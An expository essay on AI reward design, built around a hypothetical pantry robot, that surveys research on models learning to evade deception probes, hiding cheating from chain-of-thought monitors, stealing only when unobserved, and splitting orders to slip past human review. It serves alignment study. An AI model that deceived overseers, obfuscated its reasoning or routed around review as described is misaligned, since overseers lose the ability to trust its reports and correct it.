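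Byrnes doesn't share the worry about two aims, because an agent can endorse having parts with different aims. He says he would happily use AlphaZero without wanting to give it his own goals, and that even with full access to his brain he wouldn't retrain his vision to maximise dopamine, because he wants to see what is there. But he admits the parts may also try to trick each other, and that AlphaZero is a reassuring example partly because it isn't a powerful agent pursuing goals in the world.

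### Rewards computed from an agent's own activations

So far the reward has depended on what happens in the pantry or what the robot perceives there. A designer might also want to penalise a thought, such as a plan to tell the household that the shelves are full when they aren't. To do this, the designer needs to read the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier that estimates from those numbers whether, say, the network is planning to deceive someone.

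Many safety researchers consider it dangerous to train on such a reading. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called it "the Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025. Training can remove the bad thought or move it to where the probe doesn't detect it, and the designer can no longer tell which happened.

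*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, February 2026) accepts this argument for the straightforward version with language models but makes an exception for agents built more like brains. Byrnes starts from compassion, which makes people feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear the friend. In his view, the brain's reward must therefore depend on particular activations inside its learned world-model, so evolution already uses a version of the forbidden technique.

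Byrnes argues that penalizing deception found by a probe works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. His simplified model is close to the formula $V = wb$, where the desires $w$ are weights on the beliefs $b$. Suppose a probe reads $b$ and lowers the reward when it finds deception. The lower reward changes $w$, so the agent comes to dislike deceptive plans. It doesn't change the world-model's parameters $\theta$, which are trained only on prediction error, so no gradient pushes the beliefs into a form that the probe can't read.

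On 13 February he added a correction. Suppose the agent can already think of two deceptive plans, one that sets off the probe and one that doesn't. The prediction-error gradient doesn't favour the undetected plan, but if the agent happens to try that plan and gets a high reward, it will try it more often. A plan that only partly evades the probe can also earn some reward and lead the agent step by step to one that evades it fully.

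This could happen quickly with the pantry robot. Suppose an honest report to the household earns 6 points, a detected lie 1 and an undetected lie 9, and each round of training multiplies the odds of choosing a plan by $e^{0.1r}$, where $r$ is its reward. If the robot initially tells the undetected lie 1% of the time and is otherwise honest, it tells that lie more than half the time after 16 rounds. If it never tells the lie, this training can't make the lie more likely. Byrnes finds this somewhat reassuring, because reward can't directly create the undetected plan if the agent's beliefs don't already contain it. It becomes less reassuring as the world-model improves, since a good model of the household may eventually include the probe and its blind spots.

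One reader suggested that compassion might be hard to evade because people need accurate ideas of what others feel. Byrnes replied that a belief can stay accurate while its connection to desire weakens. For example, a person may know that someone is angry but have learned, without noticing, to avoid whatever triggers the emotional reaction. He thinks this happens often, and he doesn't regard the brain's version as a complete solution for AI.

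### What happens in a language model

A language model has no obvious boundary between beliefs and desires, and Byrnes calls this a huge difference from the brain. But the usual way of training language models with reward doesn't send a gradient through the probe either. The model writes many answers, and training makes each one more or less likely according to its reward $R$, compared with the average $\bar{R}$:

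$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - \bar{R})\,\nabla \log \pi(\text{answer})\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The probe's reading affects $R$, which only scales the update. So in a language model, too, such training puts no direct pressure on the activations to fool the probe, as Taufeeque and colleagues prove in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. An indirect risk remains because the same parameters produce both the answers and the activations.

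Taufeeque and colleagues found two ways for a model to evade a probe. It can change what it writes, for example by presenting a cheat as good engineering, so that the probe would not flag even the original model's activations on that text. Or its activations can drift as its behaviour changes. The researchers asked models to write Python functions and showed them the test that would score the result, so a model could cheat by writing in the expected answer. During training, the chance that a general deception probe rated a random deceptive answer above a random honest one fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe trained on this task scored 1.00 on this measure, so the activations still contained the information in another form. The models also became more likely to describe this kind of cheating as acceptable.

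The drift happened even without a probe penalty, and adding one didn't make it larger. When the researchers combined a strong penalty with a strong incentive to stay close to the original model, all four models learned honest solutions and passed as many tests as models with no incentive to cheat. Gupta and Jenner got a more worrying result in *RL-Obfuscation*, where they rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe missed. About 30% of the evasion remained when they ran identical text through the original and trained models, so some of the change was in the activations. Their task offered no honest way to earn a high reward, which may explain the difference.

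These results have shifted part of the 2026 debate from whether to ban the technique to when it is acceptable. By July, defenders were arguing that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that a probe can be one such measure if developers keep others with unrelated errors in reserve. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad et al., 2026) added another safeguard by having its probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. Drift in the trained model therefore couldn't affect the reward, although misleading text still could.

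Critics reply that nobody knows how closely the reserve measures are related to the one used in training, and that commercial pressure would lead companies to assume the best. Repeatedly retraining the probe is especially risky because it rewards the model for becoming hard to probe. Another reply to Byrnes proposes improving a written prompt instead of the model's parameters, so that people can read what the system has learned before they accept it. This helps only if the model interprets the prompt as they do.

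### When training acts on the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it to check whether the model is cheating. This works best if training doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look good. Google has measured what can happen when training acts on the reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, where the training signal had access to the reasoning. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more common. Anyone monitoring only the words would have thought that cheating was declining. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning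 them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

In a comparable run where the training signal had no access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning cheating. It is weaker evidence that this training caused the rise in cheating, which might have happened anyway. The case resembles Ned's because the training signal changed the record of what the model was doing. However, a model that stops writing about a shortcut may still represent it accurately in its activations, whereas Ned stops seeing spiders.

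In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it avoids training against its monitors. Such a policy works only if the training code implements it correctly. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models. An earlier, smaller error of the same kind had also affected one of them.

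Keeping the reasoning out of the reward function may not be enough. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports early experiments in simple environments that penalized only the model's final output. A model penalized for admitting in its output that it had cheated also stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. The same parameters produce both texts, so behavior learned in one can carry over to the other.

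### Gradient routing

A stop-gradient needs a known boundary, such as the point where $b$ enters the value function. Cloud and colleagues (2024) proposed a more flexible barrier in *Gradient Routing*. The programmer attaches a mask to each training example, which determines how much that example can change each parameter:

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\, m_i(x)\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

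Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $m_i(x)$ is 1 if example $x$ may change parameter $i$ and 0 if it may not. In the pantry robot, examples with reward would have a mask of 1 for $w$ and 0 for $\theta$, and examples with only observations would have the reverse. The network could still use all its parameters when it runs.

In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits, and used the masks to make one half of the compressed code represent 0 to 4 and the other half 5 to 9. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a later version of the method to direct a language model's knowledge of biology into a chosen set of parameters so that they could delete it. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many steps of further training as it did after a common method of making models forget. These tests show that masks can control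 where a network stores what it learns, but not that they can separate beliefs from desires. It is much harder to label part of a decision as a desire than to label a text as biology.

Cloud raised this difficulty in reply to Byrnes. He suggested letting rewards based on a model's activations change only the parameters responsible for desires, but said it isn't clear that such parameters exist, or how to create them without making the model less capable. A builder might have to impose the division from the start of training, or might be able to find it afterwards. Cloud also asked whether training would still defeat the probe indirectly. Byrnes's undetected plan is one way this could happen, since the masks would let reward strengthen the plan by changing desires alone.

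### Signs that the barrier leaks

A programmer can check for a direct leak by computing the gradient of the score with respect to the world-model's parameters. In the example above, this gradient should be exactly zero with the barrier in place and is 1.05 without it. The check takes little enough compute to repeat after every change to the training code. A similar automatic check on what the reward function receives could have caught the errors at Anthropic.

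A reviewer can detect indirect leaks by examining the robot's beliefs. Wishful thinking grows with the stakes, so the reviewer can take all the shelves that the robot called 90% likely to be full and compare how often the important ones and the trivial ones are actually full. If nine out of ten shoe-polish shelves are full but only six out of ten flour shelves are, reward is probably affecting the beliefs. The reviewer can also raise the points for flour, continue training on the same observations and see whether the robot becomes more confident that it has flour.

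When a probe stops finding deception, the model may have become honest, or the probe may have stopped working. If a new probe finds deception where the old one fails, this suggests that the activations have drifted. Running the same text through the original and trained models helps distinguish this drift from a change in what the model writes. But Taufeeque and colleagues saw drift without any penalty, so the reviewer also needs to compare against a training run without a penalty before attributing the drift to the reward.

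The clearest warning sign is a detector reporting less misconduct while an independent measure shows as much as before or more, as in Google's run. For the pantry robot, a person could provide the independent measure by counting the packets in the cupboard every week.

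## Stopping the agent from choosing flattering evidence

Even with a stop-gradient between reward and belief, the robot can mislead itself by choosing where to point its camera, as it did when it learned to look away from the flour shelf. Each update to its world-model is then correct given the evidence, but reward has influenced which evidence the robot gets.

Byrnes describes the same loophole in people in *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*. Nobody keeps reopening an empty wallet in the hope of finding it full of cash, because each look corrects the prediction. But someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories, and avoid thinking about how they chose the stories. Ordinary learning from prediction errors then leads them to believe it sincerely.

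### Why people rarely look for flaws in their own plans

Byrnes uses valence to explain motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by what a person would like to be true, and confirmation bias, which is favouring evidence for what one already believes. Suppose someone dislikes the idea of doubting a belief, and knows from experience that thinking hard about a good argument against a belief often leads to doubt. Because people plan ahead, they also come to dislike the idea of reading a book that makes such an argument, so they don't read it.

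His more detailed model concerns brainstorming. A person who wants to open a coconut keeps the ending "and then the coconut is open" in mind while searching for first steps that could plausibly lead there. The valence of a thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts, so the attractive ending keeps them searching through many half-formed ideas. A person looking for flaws in their own widget design has to keep "and then the widget fails" in mind, which makes every idea unpleasant, so they tend to give up at the first excuse.

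In the pantry example, suppose the thought of full shelves has a valence of +5, the thought of the plan failing has a valence of −5, and the effort of working out a step subtracts 1 (these numbers are invented). A half-formed idea about how the wholesaler could fill the shelves gets +4 and persists, while an idea about how the wholesaler could let the household down gets −6 and disappears, however likely it is. If the robot then judges the plan by the scenarios it can recall, it will be too confident.

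The bias favors whatever the agent wants, which may not be success. Byrnes mentions small children who make a show of failing at an easy task to prove that an adult's request was unreasonable. Similarly, a robot that earned points for shopping trips would prefer evidence that the shelves are empty.

*Why Motivated Reasoning?* gives a different explanation, in which an old, short-sighted planner tricks a newer, long-range one. Someone playing a computer game at 10 pm knows it is time for bed, but the short-sighted planner keeps trying out thoughts until the long-range planner accepts one, such as "this turn isn't a natural stopping point". On this view, motivated reasoning is a defect that evolution hasn't had time to remove, and a designer might avoid it by not building two competing planners. Byrnes replied that any algorithm that searches for thoughts that seem good will learn not to think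 about unpleasant possibilities. Another commenter noted that gamblers overrate their lottery tickets without obvious short-term benefit, which fits Byrnes's explanation better.

If Byrnes is right, the problem will also affect AI systems that can direct their own thinking and choose what to learn from. He thinks a designer could prevent it by taking that control away, but that the AI would then be much less competent or much slower to learn.

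### Ten photographs of the top shelf

Suppose half the pantry's shelves are full on an average evening. The top shelf is full nine evenings in ten because the household rarely uses what is on it, and the robot photographs only that shelf. The robot starts from a uniform prior, meaning that it considers every possible stocked share from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $n$ photographs, of which $s$ show a full shelf, its estimate of the share is

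$$\frac{s+1}{n+2} = \frac{9+1}{10+2} = \frac{10}{12} \approx 0.83$$

The robot also gives a probability of only 0.6% to the share being half or less. More photographs make the problem worse. After 90 full shelves in 100 photographs, the robot's estimate is 91/102, or 0.89, and it is even more confident in that estimate.

The arithmetic is correct, but the robot has treated photographs of one shelf as a random sample of the pantry. A reasoner that took its own choice of shelf into account would apply the 10/12 to the top shelf only. If it considered the other nine shelves unrelated to the top one, it would expect each of them to be full half the time:

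$$\frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{10}{12} + \frac{9}{10}\cdot\frac{1}{2} \approx 0.53$$

This is close to the truth partly by luck, because the uniform prior is centred on a half. The more dependable gain is that the reasoner knows it has no evidence about nine of the shelves, which gives it a reason to look at them. If full shelves tend to occur together, the best estimate is between 0.53 and 0.83.

A learned world-model may never make this correction, because its training penalises only errors in predicting what it observes. While the camera stays on the top shelf, "the pantry is usually full" predicts the photographs as well as "the top shelf is usually full" does. The model would favour the second only if it represented why the camera points where it does. In a brain-like agent, the thought of why the camera points there may itself have negative valence, like the thought of how one chose those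 50 news stories.

In *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, Eiser, Fazio and colleagues show a small neural network failing in this way. The network had to learn which of 36 virtual beans were good to eat. When it received the right answer for every bean, it classified all 18 good beans and all 18 bad ones correctly. When it learned only from the beans it chose to eat, it recognised an average of 17.5 bad beans but only 12.6 good ones. This happened because the training rule did not correct for the network's own choices, even though it gave no extra weight to bad outcomes.

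### When selection makes beliefs too gloomy

The network's errors were pessimistic, unlike the pantry robot's. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. A learner tends to drop an option after a disappointing result, so an unlucky start goes uncorrected. After a lucky start, the learner keeps trying the option and discovers its real value. Denrell and March conclude that learning from experience is biased against risky and unfamiliar options.

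Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if the learner keeps trying a disappointing option, but less often. In his example, an option's results have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results average above zero, but only once more if they don't. A first average of +1 shrinks, on average, to $2/12 \approx 0.17$, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to $-2/3 \approx -0.67$. Across all possible first results, the mean final estimate is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero. Ideal Bayesian learners would be right on average, but Denrell shows that, with normally distributed payoffs and priors, most of them would still end up too pessimistic.

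The same robot can make both kinds of error. If it looks only at shelves that please it and generalises from them, it will overrate the pantry. It will also underrate a good wholesaler if a storm delays its first order and it never orders there again.

### What people do

People sometimes pay to avoid information. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) review the evidence and call avoidance active only if people know the information exists and would avoid it even if it were free. In one experiment, 5% of participants gave up $10 rather than learn whether they had one herpes virus, and 16% did so for a second virus, which most participants considered more serious. In a survey of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never came back for the result. Only 23% of these said they were afraid of it, so fear kept away about 4% of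 those tested.

Other studies in the review show biased attention. Brock and Balloun (1967) played speeches through static that listeners could remove by repeatedly pressing a button. Smokers pressed it more during a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than during one asserting it, and non-smokers did the reverse. But curiosity can counteract avoidance. Eliaz and Schotter (2010) found that participants would pay to learn a fact that could not change their decision.

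Evidence for the hot stove effect comes from *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, in which Fazio, Eiser and Shook gave people the bean task as a computer game. The 88 students in the first experiment learned a bean's value only by eating it, and afterwards they classified 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones. In a second experiment with 208 students, this gap disappeared when the game also showed the value of each rejected bean. This counts against the idea that people simply pay more attention to bad outcomes.

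Decisions about trust show a similar pattern. *Trust versus Rationality* (Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer) describes a game in which a player can keep $5 or hand it to a stranger, who receives $20 and can return $10. Players in two studies put the chance of repayment at 45% and 59%, but 79% and 90% of the strangers repaid. *Why So Cynical?* reports that people were less cynical if they always learned what the other person would have done, even after choosing not to trust them.

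Selection doesn't explain everything, though. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, people adapted more slowly to an option that improved than to one that got worse, even when they saw the results of both options. They chose the better option 52% of the time after an improvement and 64% after a decline. When they saw only the results of their own choices, the figures were 44% and 67%. Hiding the other results roughly doubled the gap, from 12 to 23 percentage points.

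The effect may also depend on whether people stand to gain or lose. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, misled people into thinking that two identical bags of coloured balls differed, then let them draw freely. The false belief faded among the 300 people who could win points, but among the 301 who could lose points it persisted if losses were rare. This contrast is weaker than it first appears, because people in the rare-loss group still saw an average difference of 7 percentage points between the bags, compared with 4 in the matching group playing for gains.

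### Inspections that the robot doesn't schedule

The bean experiments suggest letting something other than the robot's desires choose some of its observations, such as a random number generator that picks the shelf for one photograph in ten. This does little if the world-model weights all the photographs equally, because the full share among them is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86$. The training program also has to weight each photograph by the inverse of its chance of being taken. That chance is 0.91 for the top shelf and 0.01 for each of the others, so one photograph of a lower shelf counts as much as 91 of the top one. This weighting removes the bias, but the estimate will vary widely until the robot has many photographs of the lower shelves.

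Photographs are easy to get, but the robot can learn about a wholesaler only by risking an order. Eiser and colleagues found a similar risk when they made a version of their network more willing to eat beans it had rated as bad. The gap between good and bad beans nearly vanished, but nine networks ran out of energy and "died" before the researchers had ten survivors, compared with none at the normal setting. Denrell and March describe the same trade-off, in which a learner that is slower to reject good options also sticks with poor ones for longer.

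To see whether the inspections are working, a reviewer can compare each unscheduled photograph with the robot's forecast just before it. A rational learner can't expect its next observation to move its belief in a particular direction, so the differences should average about zero. If the robot forecasts 83% and the random photographs show 50%, its beliefs are still too rosy. Another bad sign is a camera that mostly seems to fail at the lower shelves. (A robot that disables inspections on purpose is tampering, which needs other defences.)

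### Attention that valence doesn't control

Byrnes calls attention voluntary when the brain's main reinforcement-learning system directs it through valence, and involuntary when anything else does. Attention to an itch is involuntary. He thinks the itch signal reaches the brainstem, which then restricts the cortex to thoughts about the itch. An unpleasant thought still disappears, but the next one is about the itch too. In his view, anxiety works similarly, which is why a parent whose child has missed a curfew keeps imagining accidents.

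A designer could give the robot an alarm that keeps its attention on any shelf it hasn't photographed for a week. But the designer would have to choose the triggers in advance, and the alarm would use thinking time even when the robot could do nothing about the shelf. If the log shows the same alarm recurring night after night with no new photograph or purchase, the robot is ruminating. The triggers are wrong if food runs out and no alarm goes off.

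### Paying for news, good or bad

The camera could also have its own reward, like the signal that Byrnes thinks some visual areas receive for finding important things. Suppose this reward is the size of the change that a photograph makes to the forecast for a shelf, whether up or down. If the robot believes with probability $p$ that a shelf is full, the expected change is

$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

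This value is 0.18 for the top shelf, where $p = 0.9$, and 0.5 for a shelf the robot knows nothing about, so the camera moves to the lower shelves. Multiplying the value by each shelf's importance would make the camera check the flour before the shoe polish.

The camera could then keep returning to a biscuit shelf that children raid at random, because looking more often doesn't make the shelf more predictable. A reviewer would see many photographs that changed a forecast but few that changed the shopping list. The importance weights are another weak point, because if they come from the value function, the camera will neglect whatever that function wrongly scores as trivial.

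### A second party paid to find flaws

Companies often give the search for flaws to a "red team", a separate group whose job is to make a plan fail. Byrnes points out that valence helps this group find flaws. A second agent that earns points for each confirmed flaw would similarly find "and then the wholesaler lets us down" an attractive ending.

Such an agent also selects its evidence, but in the other direction. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Babcock and others (1995) in which negotiators predicted a judge's ruling and earned money for accuracy. Those who learned which side they were on before reading the case made more biased predictions than those who learned it afterwards, and they more often failed to settle. A household using a red team therefore also needs someone who has taken neither side to decide which flaws are real. The household can test the red team by planting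 known faults, such as an order for out-of-date flour, and counting how many the red team reports. If the red team catches the planted faults but most of its other reports are false, it is too quick to report faults.

### Rewarding the habit of checking

Byrnes recommends that people make it less unpleasant to be wrong and attach positive valence to thoughts such as "I always look for reasons why my plans might fail". In the earlier example, suppose the valence of failure rises from −5 to −2 and the thought of being a careful checker adds 4. An idea about how the wholesaler could fail then has a valence of $-2 - 1 + 4 = +1$ and persists.

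People often learn such habits on their own when mistakes soon hurt them. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they are wrong. Mistaken political beliefs rarely hurt the believer so directly. Byrnes expects a sufficiently smart AI to see the value of accurate beliefs and develop the habits itself. A study in the review by Golman and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. Kahan and others (2012) found that views on climate change were most polarised among people with the highest scientific literacy. Intelligence may help people defend what they want to believe, at least when being wrong does them little harm.

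The pantry robot is in that position, because an empty shelf has no consequence for it unless the camera sees it. Its designer would have to add one, for example by scoring the robot's forecasts against a weekly count of the packets. Rewarding the robot for checking would be easier, but it could earn that reward by photographing the top shelf 20 times a night, in which case the log would show more and more checks but hardly any changes of plan.

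## Giving the evaluator information that the generator does not control

A weekly count of the packets can correct the pantry robot because the robot doesn't produce the count. Similarly, in Byrnes's account of the brain, the Steering Subsystem can use its own senses and bodily signals to override the learned guess about a thought's valence.

New information enters the learned score when the Steering Subsystem overrules a guess. Suppose the robot values its dealings with the wholesaler at +6 at every moment, from placing the order to unpacking the boxes. If the Steering Subsystem accepts every guess, each guess matches the next, so every error is zero and the score stays at +6 no matter how many deliveries of flour are mouldy. But suppose a sensor detects mould during unpacking, and a fixed rule replaces the last guess with −4. If the robot corrects a tenth of each error, its learned guess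 for unpacking falls from +6 to +5. Over later deliveries, the correction spreads back to the moment of ordering.

The Steering Subsystem can also override a guess by comparing another entry on the scorecard with the state of the body, as the robot did with its battery. Byrnes's main example is an experiment with salt.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, fitted 12 rats with tubes for squirting liquid into their mouths. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then the rat got a solution three times as salty as seawater. Sugar solution followed the appearance of a lever in the opposite wall, and nothing followed a third lever. The rats didn't have to press the levers to get either solution. After at least 50 pairings, they turned away whenever the salt lever appeared, and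 sometimes stayed pressed against the far wall.

The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain's signals of severe salt deficiency, which these rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before, so the drugs hadn't just made them more interested in levers in general. They also hadn't learned that salt now tasted good, because they hadn't tasted it since the injections. Days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the lever lost some of its appeal, again without a new taste of the strong solution.

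Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula for the motivational value of a cue:

$$\tilde V(s_t) = (r_t + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Here $r_t$ is the value learned in training, and $\kappa$ represents the current state of the body and brain, with $\kappa = 1$ if nothing has changed since training. Suppose $r_t = -2$ and the rat expects nothing afterwards. The cue is worth −2 when $\kappa = 1$ but about +2.6 when $\kappa = 100$.

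If the same $\kappa$ applied to every cue, the sugar lever would have become more attractive too. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, conclude that the rats' brains must have predicted that salt was coming, as well as how unpleasant it had been. A stored score alone would have kept the rats away from the salt lever.

### Did anything get overruled?

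Byrnes's explanation in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) is that the valence Assessor still predicted something bad, because all its training experiences had been bad. But another Assessor predicted the taste of salt, and an innate rule in the Steering Subsystem treats salt as good when the body lacks it. The Steering Subsystem therefore overrode the valence Assessor's prediction.

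Byrnes contrasts this with an experiment on thirst by Dickinson and Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar-water and pull a chain for food pellets. In a later test, the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, and they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had drunk sugar-water while thirsty did prefer the lever. According to him, the innate circuits already had a rule that drinking is good during thirst, and the learned world-model predicted a drink, but no Assessor passed that prediction on.

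Distance from the reward may explain the difference. The salt arrived as soon as its eight-second cue ended, whereas a thirsty rat had to press the lever, walk to the dispenser and open a flap. Byrnes thinks that predictions of tastes and bodily reactions fade much faster with distance than predictions of valence. In a related study, rats trained to press a lever while hungry kept pressing it when full, but rarely opened the flap to get the food. Dickinson had a similar experience after he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and vomited. The next morning he went looking for more watermelon and felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls. In January 2026 Byrnes added that some bodily predictions in humans reach further, since Dickinson would probably have felt sick at the mere idea of watermelon once he had gagged on it.

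If this is right, a fixed rule may stop the robot from shelving mouldy flour but not from ordering it a week earlier. To prevent the order, the designer would need an Assessor that forecasts mould a week ahead, and its forecasts would repeat the world-model's mistakes about the wholesaler.

In Dayan and Berridge's account, the brain calculates the lever's value afresh by combining the predicted taste with the body's current state, so it needs no overruling step. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models salt appetite in a similar way, by giving an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent a drive function that measures how far its body is from balance. Byrnes isn't certain of his own account, because the rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty feed, and their valence Assessors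 could then have learned the rule from experience. He considers this less likely, but the experiment doesn't exclude it.

A designer can use this arrangement without settling the dispute. To reverse a learned score when circumstances change, the evaluator must have a measurement of what the agent currently needs and a forecast of what will happen, not just of how good it will be.

### Evaluators that see only behaviour

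Suppose the household puts scales under the pantry shelves and connects them directly to the fixed part of the evaluator. The robot can no longer earn points by misreading a photograph of an empty shelf. But the scales measure only weight, so they don't show whether the robot bought the flour or took it from the neighbour.

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on the agent's visible actions and the state of the world. His main objection in *Reward Function Design* is that such a function's penalty for stealing is really a penalty for getting caught. The agent learns from the penalties it receives, and an undetected theft brings none.

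Suppose taking the neighbour's flour saves the robot effort worth 3 points, but costs it 20 if the neighbour catches it. The chance of getting caught is 50% when the neighbour is home and 1% when the neighbour is out. The average rewards for stealing are

$$3 - 0.5 \times 20 = -7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3 - 0.01 \times 20 = +2.8$$

If the neighbour is home half the time, a robot that can't tell when he is home averages −2.1 from stealing and learns not to steal. A robot with a better world-model learns to steal when the neighbour is out. The household would have to raise the penalty above 300 to deter it, and no penalty would work if the chance of detection were zero.

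Byrnes doubts that the robot would still learn the simpler rule, "don't steal", because such agents learn exceptions easily. MuZero's value function, for example, can learn that the ghosts in Pac-Man are dangerous except when they turn blue. He also doubts that planted temptations would remove the wish to steal. A prisoner who has suffered for several failed escapes still wants to get out, and will do so if a riot leaves the front door open.

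A critic objected that overseers don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes granted that AI assistants might keep a similarly capable agent from going too far, but thought the agent would still want to break the rules if it were sure of getting away with it. The critic also pointed out that rewards usually cover a short period, so training shouldn't favour schemes that bring benefits much later. Byrnes answered that a planner can plan over a period much longer than its own past, and gave the example of his ten-year-old, who has a 30-year career plan.

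They disagree partly about what standard the agent should meet. Byrnes wants an agent that wouldn't steal even if it could, while a household that reliably limits the robot's opportunities might accept less. Byrnes also admits that his argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning often misses strategies that would earn more.

### Evaluators that read thoughts

An evaluator that reads thoughts can respond to facts that no sensor detects. Byrnes gives the example of an animal that can escape the penalty for a spider by closing its eyes. Without an evaluator that reads its thoughts, the animal will gradually learn that a hidden spider is fine.

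Byrnes proposes solving this by placing a learned detector before the reward function. Whenever a spider is in view, the detector learns which activity in the world-model goes with it. Much of that activity also occurs when the animal only believes a spider is nearby, so the detector responds and the animal gets a real penalty. Its value function therefore isn't trained to unlearn the fear. Byrnes thinks compassion works in a similar way.

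The robot could have a detector for theft, trained on the occasions when the neighbour catches it. If the detector recognises 90% of plans to steal, whether or not the neighbour is home, and each detection costs 20 points, then such a plan earns $3 - 18 = -15$ on average in both cases. (This ignores the smaller penalty from the neighbour.)

But the detector gets its information from the generator's own representations. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* asks how a designer could know that certain activations mean "human flourishing" rather than a person saying those words. Similarly, the neighbour complained in all of the theft detector's training examples, so it may have learned to recognise an expected complaint. It would then miss theft from an empty house, and the robot would again learn only to avoid getting caught. To separate theft from complaints, the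 designer would need examples of each without the other.

Another reader asked whether Byrnes's objection applies equally to imperfect evaluators that read thoughts, since an agent might get away with faking the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, noting that his pessimistic argument also covers some rewards that depend on thoughts, such as a reward for curiosity. (Whether such rewards distort the thoughts themselves depends largely on what they can train, as the probe experiments suggest.)

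A reward can be badly chosen even when the reading it is based on is accurate. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers three ways an AI with humanlike social drives might go wrong. It might care about the wrong set of beings. Its honesty and helpfulness might depend on a balance of power that wouldn't exist between humans and a much more capable AI. Or its desires for particular outcomes might eventually crowd out its desire to behave well.

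### Harmless thoughts that add up to deception

Nate Soares of MIRI describes a problem, which he calls "deep deceptiveness", that would remain even if the evaluator read each thought correctly. Whether deceiving the overseers would help an agent reach its goals is a fact about the world, and a capable agent has many general ways of finding and using such facts. It can simplify a problem, translate it into a more convenient form, or look for whatever is causing a delay. None of these steps is deceptive, but together they can produce a plan that deceives people.

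Suppose the household reviews large orders, and the robot's evaluator rejects any thought about avoiding the review. The robot notices that large orders take longer than small ones, and that orders placed on Fridays go through fastest. It treats the delays as an ordinary scheduling problem and finds the quickest solution, which is to split every large order into small ones and place them on Fridays. This avoids the review, although the robot never thought about avoiding it. The evaluator could reject all thoughts about scheduling, but then the robot couldn't plan its shopping.

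Soares supports his argument with an invented story whose details he considers implausible, so it gives no estimate of how often this would happen, but it does give a reason to distrust early success. A simple robot may stop deceiving anyone once its evaluator blocks the obvious thoughts, whereas a more capable one can gain the same advantage in other ways. Soares sees two possible solutions. A designer can ensure that deception would not in fact serve the agent's goals, or understand the agent's thinking well enough to ensure that its thoughts never combine in this way.

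A designer might also score the finished plan by its predicted effects, including whether the household will have reviewed the order. This would catch the Friday plan if the robot connected its schedule to the review, but not if it represented the problem only as a table of delivery times. A person who compared the orders with the review log could still notice the pattern, because that check doesn't depend on how the robot represents its plan.

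### Training assessors from labelled examples

The brain's Assessors predict things like tears and goosebumps, which would be of little use to a pantry robot. Byrnes suggests that designers choose their own Assessors. Some could assess safety, for example whether a plan involves deceiving anyone, and others progress on the task. He would also add perhaps 30,000 with no influence on decisions, one for each word in a dictionary, so that programmers could see what a thought is about.

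To train the Assessors, the designer could show the agent many hours of video, with labels marking where each Assessor should respond. When the agent later considers a plan, each Assessor estimates how well the plan matches what it learned from those labels. The fixed part of the evaluator then combines the estimates. Adding them is risky because a very high score on one scale can outweigh a zero on another. Suppose an honest plan scores 8 for honesty, 8 for avoiding harm and 8 for stocking the shelves, a total of 24. Lying to a food bank to get a truckload of flour scores 0, 8 and 30, a total of 38. Byrnes would make additional points count for less and less once a score is very high, or require a minimum on each scale, such as 5 for honesty, which would rule out the lie.

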